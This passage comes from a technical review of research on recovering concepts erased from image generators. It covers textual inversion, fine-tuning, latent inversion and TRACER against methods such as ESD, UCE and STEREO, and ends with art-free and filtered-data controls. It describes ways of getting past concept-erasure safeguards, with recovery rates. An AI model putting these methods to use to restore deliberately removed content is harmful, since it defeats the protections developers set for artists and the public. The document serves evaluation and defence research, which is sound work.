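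*Bits That Count*, the companion study, tested these ideas on tasks that included arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. It reports that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching for a comparable result, and that in many cases a few bits in a single example were enough to elicit much of a model's best performance. The most convincing test, which Donoway and colleagues summarise, was to teach a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication, before measuring how it learned the target task. This turned teaching into elicitation and cut the information needed by a factor of 10 to 100. Because the researchers had taught the model the skill themselves, they did not have to infer its presence from how fast the model learned.

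*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits how much of the model can change instead of how many examples it sees. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights. At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text.

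Proposition 5.2 of *Excess Description Length* needs correcting. It is meant to show how a single example can settle which of m hypotheses is true. It assumes that exactly one hypothesis gives the observed label, and that the hypotheses are spread evenly over the |Y| possible labels, with m/|Y| hypotheses giving each label. Together these conditions require m/|Y| to be 1, so there must be as many hypotheses as labels. The proposition contrasts a contribution of log|Y| bits to EDL with a gain of log m bits in generalisation, but under its own conditions these are the same number. With yes/no labels, it covers only a choice between two hypotheses. *Excess Description Length* notes in an appendix that the two quantities coincide when m equals |Y|, but treats this as a special case.

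Donoway and colleagues also state that, without the second condition, one example can contribute at most the smaller of log|Y| and log m. The 1,024 hypotheses above are a counterexample. The surprising "yes" takes 10 bits to send and leaves the learner with nothing more to learn, so the EDL is 10 bits, when their limit would be 1 bit. The log|Y| limit applies to the average over possible labels, while the limit for a single label, with m equally likely hypotheses, is log m. They also claim that a label's mutual information with the hypothesis can be large even when the label's own entropy is small. This is impossible, because mutual information is an average and never exceeds the entropy of either variable.

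The argument about elicitation does not depend on these errors. If a model can already answer in both prose and verse, and only the choice between them is undetermined, a single one-bit example can determine it and change every later answer, because there are only two candidates.

### Separate facts

Learning many unrelated facts takes much more information than choosing one hypothesis from a list. Choosing one of 50 hypotheses takes 5.6 bits, while learning 50 unrelated yes/no facts takes 50 bits, because the facts can combine in 2^50 ways and knowing one doesn't help with the next.

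Repetition makes random examples more expensive still. In what mathematicians call the coupon collector's problem, each example states one of the 50 facts, drawn at random. The first example is always new. When 49 facts are known, only one example in 50 is new, so the last fact alone takes 50 draws on average. The average number of draws needed to collect them all is

50 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50) ≈ 225

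The last five facts account for about 114 of these draws. After 50 draws, the learner has seen about 32 of the facts on average. A teacher who states each fact once can finish in 50 examples, which is the minimum if each example holds only one fact.

Donoway and colleagues use this problem as a simple model of teaching. In their calculation, the EDL per example rises until the learner has seen about 1.8 examples for every fact, or 90 examples for 50 facts, and then falls, which produces the rise and fall in the teaching curve. Real subjects are less extreme because their facts overlap. Somebody who knows how the kidneys work can guess some of the symptoms of kidney disease. But knowing the usual dose of one drug doesn't help much in guessing the usual dose of another. A general medical education includes thousands of facts like that, and a model that never saw them can't learn them all from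 ten examples.

If a model did see the facts and a developer then erased them, far fewer examples might be enough. An erasure may suppress all the facts in the same way, for example by disrupting the model's signals whenever a question is about medicine. Undoing the disruption for a few facts could then restore the rest. Testers can check for this by fine-tuning the model on 10 of the 50 facts and then asking about the other 40. A model that never saw those 40 can only guess, unless it can infer them from something else it knows, as it might infer a hidden city's identity from its distances to other cities. If the erased model answers most of them correctly, the facts were almost certainly still in its weights.

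### Questions that data cannot settle

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if different values of it would always produce different data. If two hypotheses predict the same data from a source, no number of examples from that source can distinguish them. For example, if every photographer stands to the left of the velk, a million photographs will not show whether it has a stripe on its right side.

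For some concepts, no finite number of examples is enough, however large. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) notes an infinite class in which this is true of every concept. Cut-offs on a continuous scale have this property. A teacher can place examples on either side of the cut-off, as close together as they like, but infinitely many values will always lie between them. That hardly matters in practice, since the remaining error can be made as small as anyone wants. The stripe is different because adding more photographs doesn't help.

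A generator asked to draw the right side of a velk will still draw one. Its training method and earlier training favour some hypotheses over others, so it might well draw a symmetrical animal and be correct. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) cite mathematical results showing that data alone can be insufficient to recover the underlying factors of a picture, such as shape and colour. They argue that modern generators learn at least some of these factors anyway. Both claims can be true, because training can favour one hypothesis where the data allow several.

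Testers have a similar problem with an erased concept, because a generator that can no longer draw griffins might produce the same pictures for every ordinary prompt as one that still can but doesn't when asked.

Park and colleagues observed such a hidden ability in small diffusion models. They trained the models on 2,048 pictures each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. At first, the models tended to draw one of the familiar kinds instead. Later in training, the researchers could get small blue circles by adjusting the models' internal signals, well before a plain request produced them. During that period, a test based on prompts would have missed the ability. These were toy models trained on very simple pictures, but that simplicity also let the researchers be sure what was in the training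 data.

Fine-tuning gives testers evidence they can't get from prompts, because a model that still holds the concept should learn it faster than the reference model, which was never trained on it. If both learn it equally fast, the test doesn't show whether the first model still holds the concept.

### Selecting and building

The analogy with re-identification works well when the model already contains the concept that the examples point to. Each varied example rules out some of the candidate concepts, and the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Examples that overlap add little. One could define a counterpart of unicity as the share of concepts that a given number of examples singles out. If a model's concept of a griffin has been suppressed, a few pictures can single it out, much as four sightings can single out a phone user.

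The analogy fails when the model has to build something new. A generator always produces a picture, whereas a search program can report that it found no match. The models that could not yet draw small blue circles drew something familiar instead, and nothing in such a picture reveals that the concept is missing. Those models later gained the ability through further training, but extra facts about a person can't restore a missing record. Fine-tuning still can't create information, so the examples have to supply whatever the model lacks and cannot infer.

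Most concepts require some of each. Learning the velk, a new combination of familiar parts, is mostly selection. A new painter's style may be mostly a mixture of familiar colours and brushwork, but if it includes a way of drawing hands that no other painter uses, teaching it would take more pictures. For a withheld subject such as medicine, the number of examples needed should grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts the model cannot infer from the rest of its training.

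## Recovering concepts erased from image generators

Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly brought back objects and art styles that developers had erased from image generators, sometimes with a single reference picture. It is hard to tell whether the model had kept the concept or learned it from the reference pictures.

### What erasure changes

Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, fine-tunes a generator so that a prompt for the unwanted concept no longer produces it. Gandikota and colleagues published the method in 2023, and many later tests include it. At each step of drawing, the original model can predict the noise with the prompt "griffin" and again with an empty prompt. The difference between the two predictions is what the word contributes. ESD trains the new model to minimise

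‖ε_new(z_t, t, y) − (ε_old(z_t, t) − η[ε_old(z_t, t, y) − ε_old(z_t, t)])‖²

Here z_t is the noisy latent at step t, and y is the prompt that names the concept. ε_old is the prediction of a frozen copy of the original model, which gets an empty prompt when y is not listed as an input. ε_new is the prediction of the model being trained, and η sets the strength of the push.

Suppose that at one point in the latent, the original model predicts 0.5 with the prompt "griffin" and 0.2 with the empty prompt, so the word contributes 0.3. If η is 0, the new model learns to predict 0.2 for "griffin", the same as for the empty prompt. If η is 1, it learns to predict −0.1, which steers the picture away from griffins.

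Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes the cross-attention weights that convert each word's vector into signals for the image. It calculates the new weights directly, without training, so that "griffin" produces the signals of a substitute while the words on a separate list keep their own.

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, describe these two methods and five others from the same period. One of the others, *Forget-Me-Not* (2023), defines forgetting as separating the prompts for a concept from its visual content, so that the model keeps as much of its general ability as possible. This definition requires only behavioural suppression. ESD also requires only that, because its formula doesn't penalise the model for drawing a griffin when the input doesn't name one.

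### A new word for an old concept

Textual inversion is a technique for adding a user's own subject, such as a pet, to a generator. It leaves all the model's weights frozen and fits one new word. To the model, a word is a vector, which in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a list of 768 numbers. A program has the frozen model predict the noise in noisy copies of the reference pictures, and adjusts the vector v to reduce the error:

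v* = argmin_v E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, v)‖²

E stands for the average over the reference pictures, the steps t and the random noise ε. The noisy latent z_t now comes from a reference picture, and ε_θ(z_t, t, v) is the frozen model's prediction when v is in the prompt. The vector with the smallest error is v*. Ordinary training minimizes the same error by adjusting the weights, which stay fixed here while v is adjusted. The user can then put v* into a prompt like any other word.

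The program changed none of the model's weights, so if v* brings back an erased griffin, the weights that draw it must already have been there. The new word adds only 768 numbers to a model with hundreds of millions of weights, so it seems to select something the model can already draw.

Pham and colleagues used textual inversion against all seven erasure methods, modifying it for two of them. They fitted each new word to six pictures for an art style and 30 for an object. The ten objects included a church and a parachute. After erasure, an image classifier recognised the object in 9.9% of pictures on average. With the new word, it recognised the object in 57.9%, compared with 77.9% for the original model. For art styles, 50 people rated from one to five how confident they were that a picture had the same style as an artist's real work. The average rating rose from 1.31 after erasure to 3.7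 with the new word, which was higher than for the original model's pictures.

Two of the seven methods only steered image generation without changing the weights, so those models must still have contained the concepts. Without these two, the average for objects rises from 3.5% to 50.0%. The rates also vary widely between objects. With Forget-Me-Not, parachutes reappeared in 93.4% of images and churches in none. Pham and colleagues report that the few models that resisted recovery could also produce poor images for unrelated prompts, so general damage may explain some of the failures.

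They also took words they had fitted to erased models and used them in the original Stable Diffusion, where the words again produced the concept. A word that worked only because of some quirk of the erased model would probably have failed in the original. The result fits their explanation that erasure moves a concept to a different place among the word vectors instead of removing it.

Many different fitted words can represent the same concept. *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024) reports fitting 50 words for van Gogh's style. Their similarity to the vector for his name centred on zero, about what one would expect from random vectors, so blocking the name and its near neighbours would miss most of them. In *SuMa* (2025), the experimenters removed each fitted word from the model and then searched for another. The first four words all carried a good deal of information about the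 concept, but removing every combination of the first three also disabled the later ones. The alternatives therefore lie in a small part of the space of possible words.

### The same attack on sturdier methods

Later tests included erasure methods built to withstand attacks. Weng and colleagues tested one called Receler, along with ESD and UCE, on ten everyday objects. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods, including a sturdier one called STEREO, on ten objects and three art styles. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also tried textual inversion on STEREO, to compare it with their own attack. The table gives the share of pictures that showed the erased concept after textual inversion.

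| Test | ESD | UCE | Sturdier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues, ten objects | 60.1% | 59.4% | not tested |
| Weng and colleagues, ten objects | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% (Receler) |
| Lu and colleagues, ten objects and three styles | 31.8% or 65.9% | 71.2% | 6.3% (STEREO) |
| Xiang and colleagues, tench only | 40.0% | not tested | 2.0% (STEREO) |

Recovery rates for ESD range from 31.8% to 91.1%, so the rate depends on the test as well as the erasure method. Weng and colleagues used broad categories, such as airplanes and dogs, and counted a picture as a success if a detector found the object in it. ESD models recovered to 95% of the original model's level in that test, but to 77% in the test by Pham and colleagues, which used narrower categories and a stricter measure. Lu and colleagues tested two variants of ESD. The variant that changes only the cross-attention layers was much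 easier to reverse, with a recovery rate of 65.9%, than the one that also changes other parts of the network.

Weng and colleagues fitted each word to only one picture. When they fitted the words using the original model instead and then used them in the erased models, the concept returned in 41.2% of pictures for ESD, 35.7% for UCE and 12.4% for Receler. Slightly perturbing the reference pictures before fitting raised the rate to 74.0% for ESD and 54.2% for UCE, but hardly changed it for Receler.

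Erasure methods that better resist recovery tend to do more damage to a model's general ability. Lu and colleagues also erased concepts by gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the noise in pictures of the concept badly. Textual inversion then recovered the concept in only 0.6% of pictures. The same models drew unrelated objects recognisably in only 52.2% of pictures, compared with 52.8% for STEREO and 75.0% for UCE. This damage is serious, but it can't be the main reason that textual inversion failed, because models that still draw unrelated objects correctly about half the time should not fail almost completely on one concept.

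Lu and colleagues tried adding extra random noise at every step of image generation, which requires no reference pictures. The share of pictures showing the erased concept rose from 3.6% to 30.7% for the ESD variant that changes only cross-attention, and from 1.0% to 27.7% for the other variant. However, they ran each prompt several times and kept the picture that best matched the concept. They used seven noise levels. If that meant seven independent tries, luck alone would have raised 3.6% to about 23% and 1.0% to about 7%, so only the rise from 1.0% clearly needs another explanation.

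### Could the word contain the picture?

At 16 bits per number, a word vector holds 12,288 bits, or about 1.5 kilobytes. That is enough for a crude thumbnail, so in principle the vector could store a reference picture instead of representing a concept. The fitting procedure makes this difficult because the same vector has to work from every random starting noise, and a vector fitted to 30 pictures has to capture what they share. A vector that Weng and colleagues fitted to one airplane picture could also have captured the pose and background, and their detector would still have counted a near-copy of that picture as an airplane.

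A likelier problem is that the learned word describes the erased concept in terms of other concepts. A generator never trained on griffins may be able to draw eagles and lions, and a vector between the two might produce an image close enough to a griffin to count as one. Recovery would then show that the erased model can draw a griffin when given a good description, which is also true of a model that never had the concept. Testing for this requires a comparison with a model that was never trained on the concept.

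Pham and colleagues ran two such controls. First, they tested how well textual inversion reproduced film characters with the original Stable Diffusion. They searched a collection of web pictures similar to the model's training data and found many of Sonic and Miles Morales, few of Gwen Stacy, and none of Spider-Man 2099, whose film came out after the collection was made. Textual inversion reproduced Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099 much less well than the other two, although the model had plenty of pictures of another Spider-Man to build on. Second, they trained one small generator on all ten handwritten digits and another on every digit except 0. Textual inversion produced a worse 0 with the second model.

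Both controls support the view that textual inversion works best on concepts the model already has. But Pham and colleagues show the results only as sample pictures, without recovery rates. We therefore can't subtract what a never-trained model would have achieved from the 57.9%, and the size of the residue is unknown. The digits are also much simpler than a church. For art styles, a generator trained only on photographs would be a stricter control.

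If a fitted word could make any working model draw anything, it would have worked on the sturdier STEREO models too, but it produced the concept in only 6.3% of their pictures. The high rates for ESD and UCE therefore depend on something in those models, and the simplest explanation is that they kept most of the concept. This indirect evidence is reasonably good for common objects, but weaker for any concept that a model could easily assemble from others.

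### Fine-tuning the erased model

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, allowed the weights to change. They used ESD and UCE to erase ten objects and five painters' styles from Stable Diffusion, then tried to restore each one by brief fine-tuning. They fine-tuned with DreamBooth, which trains the model to link a rare word to a small set of reference pictures, and with a reversed version of ESD, which adds the contribution of the concept's name where ESD subtracts it.

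| Share of pictures with the object | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| After erasure | 0.5% | 11.2% |
| After DreamBooth | 47.0% | 58.3% |
| After reversed ESD | 76.7% | 48.8% |

The study's text gives 59.0% for the last figure, but the ten individual results average 48.8%. Restoring an erased cassette player took less than seven minutes on one graphics card with either approach. This result is better evidence of speed than of success, because even the original model drew a recognisable cassette player in fewer than 7% of pictures.

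The formula casts doubt on the apparently complete recovery in the reversed ESD result. In the griffin example, an ESD model with η at 1 learned to predict −0.1 with the prompt and 0.2 without it, so the word contributes −0.3. Adding more of that contribution would push the picture further from a griffin. The reversal makes sense only if the contribution comes from the original model, where it is +0.3. Liu and Zhang write that the signal comes from the erased model, but in their formula the erased model's weights have a prime and the weights that supply the signal do not. If the original model did supply it, the fine-tuning copied the concept back from a model that had never lost it, which would explain why the final score is so close to the original's.

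DreamBooth raises the opposite problem, because its purpose is to teach a model subjects it has never seen. Liu and Zhang did not test it on a model that had never been trained on the concepts, so its 47.0% could be elicitation, teaching or a mixture. The results for art styles suggest that teaching played a part. On a measure of how well a picture matches a description of Rembrandt's style, the original model scored 0.19, the ESD model 0.04 and the model after DreamBooth 0.87. Restoring the model's original knowledge could not alone have raised the score to more than four times its original level. In one case DreamBooth made the erased concept appear less often, with golf balls in 68.5% of pictures after UCE and 15.0% after DreamBooth.

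### From a picture back to noise

Inversion recovers a concept without using words, by finding the starting noise, called an inverted latent, that produces a given picture. If a generator adds no randomness after the start, the same noise always produces the same picture, so a program can run the steps backwards. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, applied inversion to models altered by nine erasure methods. They found starting noise for pictures of erased concepts, such as churches and van Gogh paintings, and the models turned it back into close copies of those pictures.

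Rusanovsky and colleagues then asked whether this noise was ordinary enough to turn up in normal use. For each concept, they measured how far its noise patterns were from truly random noise, and divided this by the same distance for everyday photographs without the concept. A ratio of 1 would mean that the erased concept was no more unusual than those photographs. The highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, and many of the others were close to the ratio for the unerased model. They concluded that the models had not forgotten the concepts. But they count anything a model can generate as memory, whether it learned it from training pictures or produces it by generalising. Their test therefore doesn't distinguish an erased model from one that never saw a church but can reproduce a picture of one.

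Inversion also gives the model far more help than a new word does. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the starting noise has 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed picture, so the network may need to add very little.

Xiang and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a randomly weighted network, which had not learned any images. Ordinary inversion still produced van Gogh's style in 48% of 50 attempts, and an earlier version of their own method did so in 60%. This makes the high recovery rates that Weng and colleagues got from inverted latents, even with Receler, even weaker evidence that the models retained the erased concepts.

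*TINA+* adds a constraint to rule out such false recoveries. As real noise gradually replaces a picture, the sum of the squares of its numbers should follow a predictable course. At step t its expected value is

ᾱ_t‖z_0‖² + (1 − ᾱ_t)D

where z_0 is the compressed picture, ‖z_0‖² is the sum of its squared numbers, D is how many numbers there are, and ᾱ_t falls from 1 to nearly 0 as noise takes over. In the random network, the sum fell far below this value. *TINA+* penalises any path that does so, and with the penalty the random network recovered van Gogh's style in none of the 50 attempts.

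Xiang and colleagues used this stricter method to test twelve ways of erasing concepts, though they didn't test every one on every concept. They used an empty prompt and 50 target pictures for each of four objects (churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tenches) and for van Gogh's style. The table compares the method with the most successful of the five prompt-based attacks they tried, averaged over the four objects.

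| Erasure method | Best prompt-based attack | *TINA+* |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 50.5% | 78.0% |
| AdvUnlearn (sturdier) | 8.5% | 85.0% |
| STEREO (sturdier) | 6.0% | 72.5% |

*TINA+* recovered van Gogh's style in 60% of attempts against ESD, 68% against AdvUnlearn and 46% against STEREO. It also restored 42 of 50 parachutes in a generator with a different architecture. Xiang and colleagues conclude that even the more robust methods mainly cut the link between words and pictures and leave the visual knowledge in place.

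The success rates are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they appear. For objects, the rate hardly depends on how the developer erased the concept. All the methods may have left the same knowledge behind, or the test may give similar results whether or not the knowledge is gone. The comparison with a random network doesn't settle this, because that network can't draw anything. A better control would be a working generator that had never seen a church. It might well pass the test, since image editors routinely use inversion on people's own photographs, whose subjects the model may never have seen. The target pictures also came from the original Stable Diffusion, which gives an erased copy of that model an advantage.

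Lu and colleagues had the original model run the first few of 50 steps and the erased model finish the picture. After five steps from the original, models erased with UCE completed the concept in 42.7% of cases and those erased with STEREO in 3.2%. After ten steps, the figures were 62.1% and 21.2%, but only 3.2% for models erased by gradient ascent. STEREO appears to fail more often as the tester supplies more of the picture, from about 6% of cases with a fitted word to 21% with ten steps and 72.5% with *TINA+*. These figures come from different sets of concepts, so the comparison is rough.

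Inversion also has little practical use for recovering a concept, because it needs a separate target picture for each picture it produces, and the output closely copies the target. A fitted word is more useful because it lets the model draw the griffin in new scenes.

### Finding out what was erased

All these attacks require the attacker to know which concept to look for. Developers don't always publish what they erased, but Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, show that the weights can reveal it. Their method, TRACER, compares an erased model with the public model its developer started from. It requires neither generated images nor knowledge of the erasure method.

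Consider one of the tables that UCE edits. Subtracting the original table from the new one gives the change, ΔW. An edit aimed at griffins should alter the table's response to "griffin" more than its response to "teapot". For a single table, the basic score of a candidate word c is

s(c) = ‖ΔW x_c‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

where x_c is the vector for that word at this point in the network, scaled to length 1, and ‖ΔW‖² is the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. If the edit changed only the response to "griffin", that word would score 1, and a word whose vector was at a right angle to it would score 0. TRACER combines the evidence from all the tables that changed and can discount features that most words share. It then picks the word that explains most of the change, looks for the word that best explains what is left, and continues. When the best remaining word suddenly stands out much less from the rest,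 it concludes that it has found them all.

Deng and colleagues tested TRACER against twelve erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using a list of 1,000 object names. They counted a result as correct only if it named every erased object and no others. Average accuracy was at least 98% for every method, including the more robust AdvUnlearn and STEREO. Naming five objects out of 1,000 requires about 43 bits of information from the weights, and TRACER named all five correctly for 94% of ESD models and all UCE models. It runs in seconds, and they timed it on lists of up to 70,000 entries.

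Comparing pictures from before and after the erasure works much less well. When one object was erased, this approach ranked the right name first for 82% of ESD models. When five were erased, its top five names included only 16% of them on average. Erasing a church may also change how the model draws a castle, so changes in the pictures do not show which concept the developer meant to erase.

TRACER uses the original model as auxiliary information, much as Sweeney used the voter register. It reveals which concepts the developer chose to erase, but it doesn't enable any new images, because anyone with the original model can already generate the erased concept. If a company erased the styles of artists who had complained, an outsider could reconstruct the list of complainants. TRACER can only find names on its list of candidates, so it might miss a newly invented creature such as the velk. It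 also needs both sets of weights, so outsiders can't use it if the developer never releases the original model.

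## Teaching image generators concepts they never saw

A generator trained only on photographs would be a strict control for tests of erased art styles. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues built one in *Opt-In Art* (2024) and taught it the styles of 17 artists from about 22 paintings each.

### A generator without art

The researchers started with about 11 million camera photographs with machine-written captions. Because photographs can contain art, such as a poster on a wall, they removed every picture whose caption mentioned art, then every picture that an image-recognition model matched closely to words such as "painting" or "sketch". The two filters removed about a fifth of the collection and left 9.11 million pictures, although only 3.15% of a sample had contained art.

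One of the researchers then looked through 10,000 of the remaining pictures and found art in 71, or about 0.7%. Most were sculptures (38), logos (12) or installations (12). Three were drawings and none were paintings. As many as 2,700 paintings could still remain, because if they made up 0.03% of the collection, a sample of 10,000 would miss them all one time in 20. The researchers estimate that the training data for Stable Diffusion 1.4 contained over 191 million pictures with art.

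The text encoder, which converts the caption into vectors, could also have brought in knowledge of art. Stable Diffusion's encoder, CLIP, was trained on pictures paired with captions and may have learned what a Monet looks like. Ren and colleagues replaced it with BERT, which may associate van Gogh with sunflowers but was trained only on text. They trained the rest of the generator from scratch.

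### Two losses and 22 paintings

To add a style, Ren and colleagues trained a LoRA add-on on 9 to 50 paintings by one artist. Each painting had a caption y that described only its content, such as "people walking along a riverside path". A second caption, y*, added a phrase with a made-up name for the style. The style loss is the usual error in predicting the noise, with the second caption:

‖ε_new(z_t, t, y*) − ε‖²

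The content loss uses the same noisy painting with the plain caption, and penalises the adapted model for departing from the original model's prediction:

‖ε_new(z_t, t, y) − ε_old(z_t, t, y)‖²

The program minimises the style loss plus 50 times the content loss. The two captions differ only in the phrase that names the style, so the add-on must link the style to that phrase instead of making every riverside path look painted. The original model supplies the contrasting example, so the method needs no extra pictures. When the researchers used the add-on to restyle existing pictures, the content loss raised the average style score from 0.14 to 0.29.

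Although there were few paintings, the program used each one about 230 times on average, because training ran for 1,000 steps with five pictures in each.

### How good the imitations were

The style score comes from a network that converts a picture's style into a vector. It measures how close a generated picture's vector is to those of the artist's own works. After adaptation, the art-free model scored 0.34, compared with 0.22 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 when the prompt just named the artist. The adapted model followed the rest of the prompt slightly less well, scoring 0.21 against 0.26 on a separate measure.

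However, 0.22 is a suspiciously low score for a model trained on so much art. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, used the same style network on an earlier version of Stable Diffusion. Artists whose work was almost absent from the training data scored about 0.2, and the highest score was 0.76. Ren's 17 artists included famous painters such as van Gogh, Monet and Picasso, so their low score probably comes from the prompts. Verma and colleagues asked for "a painting in the style of" the artist, while Ren and colleagues added the artist's name to descriptions of ordinary photographs, such as a motorcycle parked near a building. The adapted model therefore beat a weak baseline, and its score of 0.34 indicates only partial imitation.

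In an online study, 42 participants saw three works by an artist and chose which of two pictures better matched the style. They chose the adapted art-free model's picture over one from Stable Diffusion prompted with the artist's name 76.2% of the time. In a comparison that included real paintings, they picked the adapted model's pictures as closest to the artist's work 17.5% of the time, and Stable Diffusion's 11.1%.

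The painter Alan Kenny let the researchers use 11 of his works to train an add-on. After seeing the resulting pictures, he thought people who knew his paintings would recognise the style: "They would spot it, and I spot it." He also called the pictures weak in composition.

Stable Diffusion did much better with StyleAligned, a training-free method that uses internal signals from one reference picture to generate a new one. This combination scored 0.47, and participants chose the adapted art-free model over it only 31.5% of the time. On the art-free model, StyleAligned scored only 0.22. A smaller comparison with five artists shows the same pattern, including for StyleID, another training-free method.

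| Style score, five artists | Art-free model | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Add-on trained on about 15 paintings | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| StyleAligned, one reference picture | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| StyleID, one reference picture | 0.11 | 0.29 |

StyleAligned and StyleID can only use what a model already has, so their low scores suggest that the art-free model lacked something. Training an add-on supplied part of what was missing. Surprisingly, the same training worked less well on Stable Diffusion, which had been trained on far more art. The settings may have suited the art-free model better, and participants rated the two adapted models about equally when they restyled existing pictures. These results give no sign that seeing millions of artworks made the next style easier to learn. However, Ren and colleagues did not vary the number of paintings for each artist, so they could not have seen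 whether that exposure reduced the number needed from, say, 20 to five. About 20 paintings were enough, but the minimum may be lower.

### Learning a style in ordinary training

A model needs more pictures to learn a style when they are scattered through a huge training collection. Verma and colleagues estimated how many without training any new models. For two sets of 400 artists, they counted each artist's pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data, generated 1,000 imitations of each artist, and looked for the count at which the style score jumped. The jump came at between 112 and 241 pictures, depending on the model and the set of artists. The lower figure is about one in 20 million of the collection's 2.3 billion pictures.

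By this estimate, a few dozen paintings that slip through a filter probably won't teach a model to imitate an artist by name. Fewer may be enough in a collection of 9 million, where each picture is a larger share of the training. A developer could also miscount an artist's pictures. Verma and colleagues found only 19 under the full name of the painter Gustav Adolf Mossa, but 15,850 under "Mossa".

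### An invented creature

An art style shares colours and shapes with photographs, so a new character is a useful second test. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), Creţu, Kireev and colleagues used Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon that first appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. They treated the model as if a perfect filter had removed Sprigatito from its training data.

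No prompt got the model to draw the creature, including 20 detailed descriptions tried five times each. After fine-tuning on 200 pictures with a LoRA add-on, the model could draw it, even wearing glasses. The paper does not report trying a smaller set, so 200 again may not be the minimum.

The creature's name might have helped the model, because "gatito" is Spanish for "kitten". They therefore repeated the training with the letters shuffled into "Gtriiaostp". The model still learned the creature and could put it in a forest, but it could not reliably give it glasses. When they adapted the text encoder as well as the image network, the creature wore glasses in 85 of 100 pictures under the shuffled name and 87 under the real one, as judged by one of the researchers. A model can therefore learn what something looks like before it can reliably combine the new word with others, and a test that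 only prompts for the creature would miss the difference. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering in general gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones.

### Combinations that need no examples

If a developer removes every picture of a purple teapot from the training data but keeps other purple things and other teapots, the model may still draw a purple teapot on request. Combining known parts is called composition, and it can let a model reconstruct a withheld combination without seeing any examples of it.

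How well a model combines concepts depends on how well it has learned each one. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) reports that progress on the individual concepts multiplies. If a model gets colour, shape and size each right half the time, independently, it gets all three right in one picture in eight. At 95% each, it gets all three right 86% of the time. Steady progress on individual concepts can therefore look like a sudden ability to combine them.

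In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small generators on simple drawn shapes, so they knew exactly which combinations each model had seen. The table shows how often the models got one property right in combinations absent from training.

| Combination, and the property scored | 25% of combinations seen | 50% seen | 75% seen |
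|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape (shape) | 93.2% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Position and rotation (rotation) | 5.6% | 73.8% | 100% |
| Size and shape (size) | 26.2% | 50.5% | 72.3% |
| Shape and number (shape) | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |

The variety of combinations mattered more than the number of pictures. With about 15,000 training pictures in every case, models got roughly 40% of unseen combinations right when they had seen each shape in two colours, and all of them when they had seen each shape in six or more. If a developer withholds only purple teapots, the model still sees teapots in every other colour and purple on every other object, which gives it the best chance of generating a purple teapot.

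Models did much worse when one of the parts was new. Generators trained on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels could draw radii up to 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. Generators trained on images containing two to seven objects drew the right number only 52.5% of the time when Sethi and colleagues asked for none, one, eight or nine. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) likewise found that standard diffusion models struggle to compose when the target lies outside the distributions they learned from.

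Scenes with several objects are harder too. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) withheld up to 80 of 100 combinations from training, and accuracy on the unseen combinations fell as they withheld more. The models were best at giving a sphere and a cube the right colours, worse at drawing the right number of objects, and worst at placing one object at a given angle from another. When asked for two everyday objects that had never appeared together in training, the model often drew only one.

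Captions that omit a detail can also lead a generator to tie a colour to an object. A generator asked for a yellow strawberry may draw a red one, because people seldom write "red strawberry" in captions. Park and colleagues reproduced this with images of triangles and circles by deleting the word "red" from the captions of red triangles. As they deleted it from more captions, requests for a blue triangle produced purple triangles and finally red ones. With the word missing from half the captions, plain requests still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 training steps, while exaggerating the colour in the request worked in every run after about 1,000. As with the small blue circles, the model was able to draw blue triangles before plain requests produced them.

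These experiments used small models, and it is harder to tell what a large model has never seen. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) uses the example of a cow jumping over a candlestick. A search of the training captions found two that mentioned both "cow" and "candlestick", but neither described that scene. One described a page of crests, with a cow on one and a candlestick on another.

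*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) suggests that, because large models know so many parts, many apparently new things may be closer to new combinations than to new concepts. Art styles may partly be new combinations too. Ren and colleagues used a program to estimate which training pictures had most influenced a given output. The top five were all photographs for a picture in the style of Matisse and all paintings for one in the style of Picasso. Such estimates are approximate, but they fit the idea that a model needs examples of a style mainly to learn what photographs don't contain. Combining known parts through a prompt has limits. The model presumably knew cats, leaves and large eyes, but 20 descriptions of Sprigatito did not specify the creature closely enough to produce it.

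### Erased or never seen

If about 20 paintings can teach a style to a model trained without any paintings, then restoring an erased style with 20 paintings does not by itself prove that the model retained any of it after erasure. Suppose that fine-tuning on 20 paintings succeeds with 95% of models that kept the style and 90% of models that never had it. A success then multiplies the odds that the style survived by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Liu and Zhang's DreamBooth results for painters have this weakness.

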